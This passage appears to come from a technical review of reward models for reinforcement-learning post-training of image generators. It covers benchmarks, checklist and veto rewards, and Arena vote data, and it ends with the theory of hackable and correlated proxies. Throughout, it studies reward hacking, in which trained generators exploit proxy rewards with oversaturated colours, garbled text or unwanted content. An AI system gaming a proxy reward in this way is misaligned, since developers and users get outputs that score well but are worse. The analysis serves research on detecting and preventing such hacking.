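The test for this blind spot uses 202 pairs of images labelled by people, each with one clean and one malformed image for the same prompt. For each pair, a reward model gets one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring it lower.

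| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Malformed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| Detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetic predictor is slightly below it, so it tended to give higher scores to the malformed images. It may have responded to differences in colour or composition between the paired images rather than to the defects.

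The detector's 0.58 is low mainly because of ties, unlike the 0.53 of HPS. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59 (78%). UnifiedReward was also right in 78% of the pairs it didn't tie. In GRPO, a tie favours neither image, so the detector would have no effect in most pairs like these, and UnifiedReward would have none in almost half. HPS always scores one image higher, and would reinforce the malformed image almost as often as the clean one.

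### ArtifactReward

The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, is a VLM judge that asks only whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the model's weights. The score is the probability of the answer "no", as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

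If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.75. In one pair of images showing shoes and a wooden chair, ArtifactReward scores the clean image 0.75 and the malformed one 0.27. HPS scores the malformed image slightly higher, at 0.336 to 0.329, while the detector and ORM score the two equally.

Only the wording of the question is tuned, using about 200 labelled images and a procedure called automatic prompt optimisation:

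1. The VLM answers the current question for every labelled image.
2. A language model receives some of the images' wrong answers, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the question.
3. The procedure scores each version by how much probability the VLM gives to the correct labels, keeps the best versions and repeats the cycle.

The first prompt asked only whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. One optimised version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

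The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high. The paper and its supplement describe no separate test set, and the procedure chooses the final question by its score on the same images used to improve it. If those images overlap with the 202 pairs, the comparison with the other reward models is not entirely fair. Rewording a question is less prone to overfitting than retraining a network, so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole lead over ImageReward. A test on new images would show whether it does.

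ArtifactReward has to be used with another reward because its question doesn't include the prompt, so a clean picture of the wrong object could get a perfect score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds similar penalties for known exploits. Some are based on a single image, and others on a comparison with the base model's image.

### Realism after training

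The researchers tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. A request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, for example, should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table gives the realism scores.

| Reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
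|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The smaller model scored higher on realism than the base model under every reward, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that each reward made the images less realistic. The smaller model's initial images may have been so poor that almost any of these rewards improved them. The larger model started from more realistic images, and its realism fell under HPS and the detector.

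Training the larger model on HPS gives the clearest case of over-optimisation in the study. GPT-4o's rating for aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its rating for realism fell and its rating for consistency dropped slightly, from 0.43 to 0.42. This generator also scored lower than the base model on two other automatically judged benchmarks for perceived quality, match to the prompt and faithfulness to reality. The evidence against the detector as a reward is weaker, because the faithfulness score rose from 0.87 to 0.90 while GPT-4o's realism rating fell.

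The malformed structures may have come from Janus-Pro itself. ArtifactReward's scores did not meaningfully increase during training on the other rewards, and the faithfulness scores of all four generators stayed within 0.03 of the base model's at both sizes. Adding ArtifactReward to the smaller model's training raised faithfulness by 0.09 to 0.17. These results fit better with the other rewards failing to remove existing defects than with their creating new ones. If so, stopping training early would not repair the defects, though it can limit damage from over-optimisation.

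Adding ArtifactReward to HPS lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the larger model from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less intense. GPT-4o is now far behind the best VLM judges, so small differences in its ratings are weak evidence. Human comparisons would be the best way to decide whether ArtifactReward's benefits outweigh any loss in aesthetic quality.

### Colour and brightness as warning signs

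Over-optimisation often changes colours, so developers can look for it without another reward model. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tracked five simple statistics while training generators on ImageReward. Each pixel has red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$ between 0 and 1.

| Statistic | Calculation for one image |
|---|---|
| Brightness | Mean of $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$ |
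| Contrast | Standard deviation of $Y$ across pixels |
| Saturation | Mean of (largest channel − smallest channel) / largest channel |
| Whiteness | Mean of the smallest channel |
| Colourfulness | $\sqrt{\sigma_{rg}^2+\sigma_{yb}^2} + 0.3\sqrt{\mu_{rg}^2+\mu_{yb}^2}$ |

In the last row, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are the standard deviations and means of two colour differences, $R-G$ (red against green) and $\tfrac{1}{2}(R+G)-B$ (yellow against blue).

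A strong red pixel with RGB values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a saturation of 0.67 and a whiteness of 0.3. A pale pink pixel with values of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 has a saturation of 0.05 and a whiteness of 0.9. Colours can therefore drift towards high saturation or towards white, and a developer who watches only for rising saturation would miss the second kind of drift.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues averaged each statistic over 3,000 generated images, using the same starting noise at every checkpoint, and compared it with the average for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. They plotted the averages for the generated images against the generators' HPSv2 scores. As they gave ImageReward more weight relative to the KL penalty, the images became noticeably brighter and whiter. They also tried a sampling method that exaggerated the difference between the generators before and after training. This produced very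 bright, white images with the highest reward scores of all, and the researchers suspect that the whiteness caused the high scores.

Adding an earlier round of training reduced the drift. The reward in that round came from a classifier trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones. Training the corrected generator on ImageReward then produced higher HPSv2 scores for a similar change in colour.

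The training reward may not fall until the images have already degraded. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), long training made colours steadily more saturated and images less varied. In one run that combined PickScore with a VLM's alignment score as the reward, PickScore eventually began to fall, but only after the colours had become extreme.

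Ba and colleagues tested whether other training statistics would reveal the problem sooner. They trained on four rewards at once, and human experts saw damage caused by HPS from step 200. Neither the mean nor the spread of the reward scores changed clearly at that point. The KL divergence for HPS did jump, from 9.2 at step 100 to 20.0, but it also jumped for the other three rewards, so it couldn't be used to tell which reward was causing the damage. By step 300 the divergence for HPS had fallen to 5.3, although the damage remained.

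Training on HPS alone produced images with over-saturated colours, harsh sharpening and vertical stripes, while training on CLIP alone produced blurred, pixelated textures. These patterns were similar across training methods. Ba and colleagues used a vision-language model to check for them every 100 steps, remove the reward responsible and return training to an earlier checkpoint. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600.

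Colour statistics can't detect a duplicated limb, which hardly changes an image's average brightness. They can also give false alarms, because people may like somewhat richer colours and a prompt for a neon sign should not produce the colours of an average photograph. For a text-to-image generator, the base model's images for the same prompts are probably a better reference than a photo collection. A large drift from that reference is a reason to ask people to compare the images, since it doesn't prove that they have become worse.

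### When people checked a narrow reward

Training on one narrow reward can also produce large gains that people confirm. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a November 2026 study by Salil Bhatnagar, examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training on GenEval's object-detector reward. Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts and had three people judge whether images matched them, without knowing which model had made each image. Two of the labellers gave the same answer for 98 of 100 images, so the answers depended little on personal taste.

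In one part of the study, a labeller looked through up to eight images from the base model until they found a correct one. Bhatnagar compared the result with a single image from the trained generator.

| Prompts | Base model | One image from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| With a position, such as one object left of another (79) | 52% with 8 images | 92% |
| Without a position (319) | 76% with 3 images | 76% |
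| All (398) | 79% with 8 images | 79% |

The tie over all prompts combines two different results. When a prompt doesn't specify a position, the base model already makes correct images fairly often, and training mainly saves the user from having to look for them. When a prompt does specify one, the base model usually draws the wrong layout, and eight attempts are often not enough to get a correct image. The comparison may slightly favour the base model, because a labeller saw its images for a prompt one after another but judged each of the trained generator's images only once, among images for other prompts.

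The trained generator also solved 20 prompts that the base model failed in 128 attempts. The base model solved only three to five that the trained generator failed in as many attempts, depending on how the labellers read ambiguous colours and counts. Given 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of the 20. Most of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

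Training seems to have changed how the generator arranges a scene. Bhatnagar tested this on 33 prompts where training had produced large gains, switching models during the 40 denoising steps. When the trained generator did the first eight steps and the base model did the rest, 89% of the gain remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. The gain also extended to everyday objects that the reward's detector can't recognise. On prompts for these objects, the share of images that passed two automatic judges rose from 67% to 93%, which would be unlikely if the generator had only learned to fool the detector.

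Some of the measured improvement was specific to the detector. Bhatnagar's detector-based judge, which resembles the reward, accepted 90% of the trained generator's correct images but only 79% of the correct images that a VLM had selected from the base model. As a result, the trained generator led by 10.8 points under this judge, compared with 5.5 points under human judgement. Most of the difference came from prompts that specify colours. The proxy reward exaggerated a real improvement, which is less serious than over-optimisation but would mislead anyone who relied on the score alone.

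### Why some narrow rewards work

One reason for the success is that the reward measured the same thing the labellers judged. Whether a laptop is to the left of a pizza has a definite answer that a detector can usually find. HPS is meant to measure people's overall preference, which is much broader, and vivid colour can raise its score without making an image better in other ways. High agreement on a narrow question is therefore more useful in training than moderate agreement on a broad one, as long as developers want to improve what the narrow question measures.

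Whether training raises human acceptance also depends on how often the base model was already correct. Suppose people accept an image only if it is both correct and well drawn, and these two qualities are independent. Across Bhatnagar's prompts, the share of images that passed both automatic judges rose from 41% to 68%. If that share measures correctness, people would accept more images after training unless training spoiled about 40% of the well-drawn ones. If the base model had already been correct 90% of the time, spoiling 10% of the well-drawn images would cancel even a rise to 100% correctness.

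Training must also preserve the qualities that the reward ignores. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, including their own method, RAM. The reward checks only whether the requested words are legible.

| Method | Text reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.56 | 4.08 | 0.82 |
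| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 3.90 | 0.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 3.01 | −0.97 |
| AWM | 0.97 | 2.83 | −0.85 |

Every run used the same reward, so the reward's agreement with people can't explain why image quality held up in some runs and collapsed in others. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because Bergmeister and colleagues used guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, for RAM but not for DiffusionNFT or AWM. Gaining the last few points of reward also seems to reduce image quality. Flow-GRPO stopped at 0.92 with its quality intact, and stopping RAM earlier gave better-looking images with less accurate text.

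The generator in Bhatnagar's study was trained with a small KL penalty, and a version trained without one was less accurate on the new prompts. The penalised generator's images scored about the same as the base model's selected images on PickScore and on an aesthetic predictor, but they were less varied. A set of 32 images for one prompt contained about 3.1 clearly different pictures, compared with 4.3 for the base model. The labellers judged only whether images matched their prompts, so their votes confirm the gain in correctness but do not show whether people would like the pictures better overall.

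## Training on millions of human votes: the Arena experiment

An obvious way to try to correct a reward model's mistakes is to train it on more human judgements. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, can test this using votes from its visitors, who enter a prompt, see images from two unnamed generators and choose the better one. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* described a reward model trained on about five million of these votes, more than four times the number of comparisons used to train HPSv3. The researchers, from Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles, used it to fine-tune two strong open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

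### A reward based on votes alone

The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. After removing careless voters and poor prompts, the researchers added a linear scoring head to Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. They made small random changes to each training image's brightness, contrast and colours, and added faint noise, so that the model would rely less on these superficial features. They don't report how often the finished model agrees with new votes.

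They then trained each generator with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from Arena users, with 24 rollouts per prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generators' images with the base model's on 1,000 other Arena prompts, judging every pair in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 means the trained generator matched the base model. The researchers tested five checkpoints from each run, reported the one with the highest win rate, and had GPT-5.4 judge it as well.

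When FLUX.2-dev was trained only on the preference reward, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. This happened with both the Arena reward model and PickScore. The table shows win rates at the best checkpoints.

| Generator | Preference reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
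| Ideogram 4 | Arena | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

Even at its best checkpoint, FLUX.2-dev trained on the Arena reward was no better than the base model when judged by Gemini (95% interval 0.480 to 0.533) and clearly worse when judged by GPT-5.4 (0.394 to 0.441). Ideogram 4 lost almost three-quarters of its comparisons. In addition to the preference reward, its runs included a reward for rendering requested text correctly, because training had damaged its lettering.

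Gemini judged FLUX.2-dev's images on separate criteria. Under the Arena reward, the images matched or beat the base model's on aesthetics, but they followed the prompt less well and got worse with further training. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single score, which lets better looks make up for a missing object. Votes also contain little information about details that voters rarely notice or base their choice on.

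### A checklist for requested content

The first addition was a reward for faithfulness, meaning how fully an image shows what the prompt asks for. It comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro turns each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions. A VLM judge answers them for every rollout, and the reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

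Some questions depend on others. For a colouring-book page with tiny skulls and cassettes, the checklist contains "Are there skulls in the image?" and "Are the skulls tiny?" If the first answer is no, the second also counts as no. Otherwise the judge might answer yes to the second because of another tiny object, and the image would get credit for skulls it doesn't contain. When Ban and colleagues removed this rule from training, the resulting generator won 45.8% of comparisons with one trained on the full method.

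The questions are narrow enough for a VLM to answer reliably. Qwen3.5-27B, the judge in the earlier paper, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. A preference score reflects the same details much less reliably. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, its HPSv3 score rose 33% and its checklist score fell about 14%.

Combining several preference rewards did not solve the problem. Stable Diffusion trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward won only 38.2% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash. The four reward models probably share a bias towards attractive images, and adding their scores would not remove it.

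Human votes support this result. Ban and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one of which came from a generator trained on both PickScore and the checklist. The last column shows estimates of how often people would prefer the base model to each other generator, assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds.

| Other generator | Votes for PickScore plus checklist | Estimated preference for the base model |
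|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.9% | – |
| Trained on PickScore | 56.2% | 50% |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 63.0% | 57% |
| Trained on all four preference rewards | 70.2% | 65% |
| Trained on ImageReward | 95.5% | 94% |

Most rows have roughly 300 votes, so the estimate for HPSv3 could be due to chance, but the estimates for the four combined rewards and ImageReward are too large to be. This is some of the best human evidence that training on preference scores alone can make images worse than the base model's, although the comparison is indirect.

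Arena votes contain some information about faithfulness, but they are an incomplete guide to it. Ban and colleagues used checklists to score 11 leading generators on 310 long, demanding prompts and concluded that a high Arena rank is a poor guide to faithfulness. Recraft V4, for example, was 29th on Arena but fourth of the 11 on the checklists. Across all 11, however, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.64.

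The checklist can't replace the preference reward either. FLUX.2-dev trained on the checklist alone had a win rate of only 0.366, and its images lost detail and requested styles. Training on both rewards raised the win rate to 0.589. The researchers standardised each reward before adding them, so that the one with the wider spread would not dominate. Standardising doesn't prevent every conflict between two rewards, as the experiments on subject-driven generation showed.

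### A penalty for unwanted additions

A generator can satisfy a checklist by making the items on it too obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse on the table, which makes it easier for a judge to find a toy but contradicts the prompt.

The researchers therefore added a constraint reward, which uses a second checklist to check that the image contains nothing the user would not want. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed too much, sometimes leaving a flat white background. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may be happy to see flowers beside it, even if the prompt didn't mention them.

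Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the training prompts by how much freedom they left, and only strict prompts activated the constraint reward:

- **Strict** prompts leave little room for additions, such as a pixel-art spaceship with no background. There were 3,140 of these among the 10,000.
- **Neutral** prompts describe a scene without ruling out other details, such as Seattle with the Space Needle, a ferry and a market.
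- **Open** prompts invite invention, such as "cat in red moccasins".

Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and their labels matched Gemini's in 89.5% of cases. They judged 20 of the 120 prompts that Gemini had labelled strict to be not strict, so the constraint reward is sometimes active when it shouldn't be.

### Why a veto is harder to exploit than a bonus

The researchers then examined 205 prompts on which the best generator so far had failed. They found two recurring exploits: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photorealistic images where the prompt asked for another style. For each exploit, they gave the VLM judge a question to detect it. For the style question, the judge compares the new image with the base model's, because it is hard to tell from a single image whether training has made the style more photographic.

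ArtifactReward, the earlier remedy for malformed images, adds a detector's score to the other rewards. Here a detector can only cancel a positive preference score. If $z$ is the standardised preference score, and $v$ is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score used for training is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a cat outside a café, and the detector looks for garbled text. The detector adds 1 to an image's score if the image passes and subtracts 1 if it fails. The last two columns show the scores after subtracting the group's mean, so training reinforces images with positive values and discourages those with negative ones.

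| Image | Preference score | Garbled text | With a bonus | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant café with a readable sign | 0.5 | No | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Striking café with a garbled sign | 1.6 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dull blank wall | −0.5 | No | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Ugly café with a garbled sign | −1.6 | Yes | −2.6 | −1.2 |

Both methods rank the readable sign first. But because the blank wall contains no text, the bonus reinforces it too, even though people don't like it. A generator could learn to raise its reward by painting blank walls. With the veto, avoiding garbled text earns no reward by itself, so the blank wall is still discouraged.

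The veto lowers the striking image's preference score to zero, but zero is still above this group's average of −0.4, so training slightly reinforces the garbled sign. The checklists can counteract this only if the image also scores poorly on them.

### What each part added

The table gives the FLUX.2-dev win rates for each combination of rewards. Each cell lists Gemini's figure first, then GPT-5.4's.

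| Training reward | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 / 0.417 | 0.461 / 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 / 0.557 | 0.577 / 0.537 |
| Constraint added for every prompt | 0.605 / 0.556 | 0.520 / 0.499 |
| Constraint added for strict prompts only | 0.642 / 0.561 | 0.581 / 0.611 |
| Detectors also added, as a bonus | 0.526 / 0.473 | 0.419 / 0.411 |
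| Detectors also added, as vetoes on every prompt | 0.559 / 0.500 | 0.570 / 0.552 |
| Detectors also added, as vetoes where relevant | 0.635 / 0.567 | 0.571 / 0.585 |
| Average of two trained generators | 0.660 / 0.572 | 0.626 / 0.623 |

Using the detectors as a bonus gave worse results than leaving them out, under both judges and with both preference rewards. Using them as vetoes avoided this but did not raise the overall win rate. The vetoes did change why the generator won. In the researchers' breakdown, clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%.

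The generators trained with and without vetoes also failed on mostly different prompts. The one trained with vetoes clearly lost to the base model on 234 prompts and the one trained without them on 204, but only 92 prompts were common to both. Averaging the weights that training had added to the two generators produced the best result in every column. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run helped less, so most of the gain seems to come from combining different rewards.

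The researchers ran each version with only one random seed, so small differences such as 0.642 against 0.635 could easily reverse. Gemini also chose the checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts that produced the final win rates, which makes its win rates somewhat too high. The main pattern held on 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* that were not used to choose checkpoints. On those prompts, the win rate was 0.527 for preference alone, 0.563 with the two checklist rewards and 0.601 for the averaged generator.

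Ideogram 4 trained on the Arena reward and faithfulness lost to the base model under Gemini, with a win rate of 0.401, but beat it under GPT-5.4, with 0.579. With the constraint reward for strict prompts, both judges preferred the trained model, with win rates of 0.553 under Gemini and 0.623 under GPT-5.4. The researchers saw no clear exploits in this version and did not add vetoes.

### Would more votes be enough?

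The researchers also directly tested the effect of more votes. They took versions of the Arena reward model from different points in its training and used each one to train FLUX.2-dev.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate under Gemini |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| All (about 5.6 million) | 0.642 |

Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 100,000 added seven points, but increasing it further to 500,000 added less than half a point. All four runs also used the faithfulness and constraint rewards, so they don't show how much additional votes would help a generator trained on preference alone.

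A comparison with the earlier results suggests that votes can't replace the checklists. The reward model trained on 10,000 votes had a win rate of 0.537 when combined with the checklists, compared with 0.507 for the model trained on all the votes without them. Adding the checklists to the full reward model raised the win rate by 13.5 points, more than the 10.5 points gained by using 560 times as many votes.

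The benefit of the larger dataset also depends on the judge. PickScore was trained on fewer than 600,000 choices and uses a much older network. Gemini rated the generators trained with the Arena reward model higher, but GPT-5.4 rated those trained with PickScore higher, by 0.611 to 0.561 when both checklists were used.

More data reduces the random error in a reward model's estimate of voters' preferences, but it doesn't change what the voters care about. If they usually forgive a missing object when the picture is beautiful, a model trained on five million votes will learn this preference more accurately than one trained on 10,000. More votes would help with rare objects or unusual styles that a small dataset hardly covers, but they won't by themselves make a reward model strict about details that voters overlook.

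### The live vote

The researchers also entered their generators on Arena's public leaderboard, where visitors compared them with other models in the same kind of blind vote. The leaderboard uses Elo scores, where a larger lead means a higher expected win rate.

| Generator | Base model | After training | Gain | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 69 | about 60% |
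| Ideogram 4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | about 20 | about 53% |

The gain for FLUX.2-dev is far larger than the margins of error. For Ideogram 4, the base model's range ends at 1,208 and the trained model's starts at about 1,211, so the two ranges don't quite overlap. If the margins of error are 95% margins, Ideogram 4's true gain could be from about 6 to 33 points.

The win rate implied by the Elo scores is between Gemini's 66% and GPT-5.4's 57% for FLUX.2-dev, and lower than either judge's figure for Ideogram 4. The comparison is approximate because Elo scores combine votes against many different models.

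These votes are the strongest evidence that the full method produces images people prefer. But the reward model was trained on votes from the same website, so the result may not hold for people with different tastes. The researchers also did not enter a generator trained on preference alone, so their evidence that such training damages these two generators comes entirely from VLM judges. The human votes in *Arena-T2I Hard* do, however, provide evidence of similar damage to an older generator.

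### Learning explicit rules from 256 comparisons

Another approach is to learn written rules from human preferences, so that developers can see what they are rewarding. *AutoRubric-T2I* does this with only 256 pairs of images:

1. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair, then turns the explanations into general rules.
2. A VLM judge estimates the probability that each image satisfies each rule.
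3. A regression gives each rule a weight so that the weighted sum of these probabilities predicts the human choices.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the rules still rank wrongly and writes new ones. The process repeats for ten rounds.

If $s_j(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ satisfies rule $j$, and $a_j$ is the rule's weight, the regression minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j\,[s_j(x_w)-s_j(x_l)]\Big) + \lambda\sum_j |a_j|$$

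The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises large weights and pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps at most 20 rules with positive weights.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, rules learned from HPSv3's data predicted 62.5% of human choices on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. But on HPSv3's own test set, the rules predicted 63.9%, compared with 74.0% for HPSv3. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially scored 61.0% on short prompts from UniGenBench++, a test of prompt following. Training it with HPSv3 as the reward lowered its score to 58.8%, while training it with the rules raised its score to 62.7%.

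The researchers also asked 30 graduate students to choose among four generators' images for 20 prompts. The students chose the generator trained on the rules in 44.8% of the 600 comparisons, well above the 25% expected by chance. The reported interval of 40.7% to 48.9% is probably too narrow, because 20 prompts are a small sample however many people judge them. The instructions encouraged the students to focus on details in the prompt, which may have favoured this generator.

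Written rules can still contain the biases of the preferences they were learned from. In one set learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the highest weight (1.52) rewards sophisticated lighting, colours and atmosphere. A rule for including every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Another, weighted 0.76, puts visual impact ahead of correct text or object counts when an image looks much better.

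The first two of these rules are enough to favour an attractive but incomplete picture. Suppose image A satisfies the lighting rule with probability 0.9 and the object rule with probability 0.3, while image B has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. With rounded weights of 1.5 for lighting and 0.5 for objects, A scores $1.35 + 0.15 = 1.5$ and B scores $0.75 + 0.45 = 1.2$. Training would favour A even though it probably lacks a requested object. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, a developer can read the rules and remove or reweight the bad ones, but scoring is slower because every image needs 20 separate judgements.

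### Using a person's judgements directly

Developers can also train a generator without a reward model by asking people to judge new images as training proceeds. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* tests this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The method makes two slightly different images from the same starting noise, and a person chooses the better one. Training then adjusts the generator's velocities along the difference between the two images, towards the preferred one.

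One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs of images in about four hours, over 50 rounds of training, and these choices were the only reward. The images came from the current generator, so the researcher could directly judge the new kinds of images that training produced. A reward model has to predict how people would judge them, which is a basic weakness of using the Arena votes, because people cast those on other generators' images before training began.

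The published results are only example pictures, which appear to improve. The researchers did not measure the improvement or ask anyone else to judge it. Only one person judged the pictures, so individual preferences were not averaged out, and the generator may have learned that person's taste.

The main obstacle to a larger test is the time people would need to judge the images. The judge spent about 4.5 seconds on each pair. In the paper's main experiments with automatic rewards, each round used 432 pairs and image quality peaked after about 200 rounds. Judging that many pairs at the same speed would take one person 108 hours, and collecting three opinions on each pair would take 324 hours of judging. At that speed, people would also miss small defects, such as an extra finger or the wrong number of objects, and training could reinforce images that look good only at a glance.

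## From image rewards to reward misspecification in general

Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning almost always optimise a proxy reward, whether the system generates images or controls traffic. Several groups have therefore studied which proxies are safe to optimise, and how far, for AI systems in general. They use "policy" to mean the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so an image generator is a policy that chooses an image for each prompt.

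### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected proxy and true reward of a policy $\pi$. The pair of rewards is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

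$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One such pair of policies is enough, even if no training run would ever move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$.

Their first example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because each extra point of proxy reward comes from cleaning a room that the owner values as much as the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

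In this example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also choose at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Image generators choose at random, since different starting noise gives different pictures. Three images from one prompt are enough to show the problem.

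| Image | Mean human rating | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the images exactly as people do. A generator that always makes B has a mean human rating of 3 and a mean proxy score of 2. A generator that makes A 45% of the time and C 55% of the time averages 2.8 on both. Moving from the first generator to the second therefore raises the mean proxy score and lowers the mean human rating. Ruling out every such case would require the gaps between proxy scores to be exactly proportional to the gaps between human ratings, which means a Pearson correlation of 1 within every prompt.

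The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy. But useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies. For example, a reward model that ranks ten finished generators correctly is unhackable over those ten, but it may become hackable once training can produce others.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking in practice. The definition counts practically every reward model for images as hackable, including those that improved a generator, so it can't help a developer choose among them.

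### A definition based on the base model

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start by observing that people choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ on the outputs of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that maximises it.

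For an image generator, the base policy is the base model and the true reward is the averaged human rating. A learned reward model is a correlated proxy if it is reasonably accurate on the base model's images. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reward model's mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$.

This definition is more lenient than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the earlier example with five images, training on scorer X raised the mean human rating from 2.67 to about 3.8 before it fell to 3.67. This is over-optimisation but not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the final mean rating is still higher than the base model's.

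A high correlation with human ratings doesn't prevent reward hacking. The reward model in the earlier example of apples and chess games had a pooled correlation of 0.91 with human ratings. A generator that always made the highest-scored image for each prompt would have a mean human rating of 2.75, compared with 3 for the base model. The correlation came entirely from the difference between the prompts, which the generator can't change.

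Image generation is a simple case for this theory. A policy that drives a car acts many times, and each action affects later situations. The theory therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. An image generator receives one prompt, returns one image and gets one score. The image doesn't affect the next prompt, so the generator's occupancy measure depends only on how often it makes each image for each prompt. The denoising steps don't change this, because the reward depends only on the finished image.

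### A guarantee from the correlation

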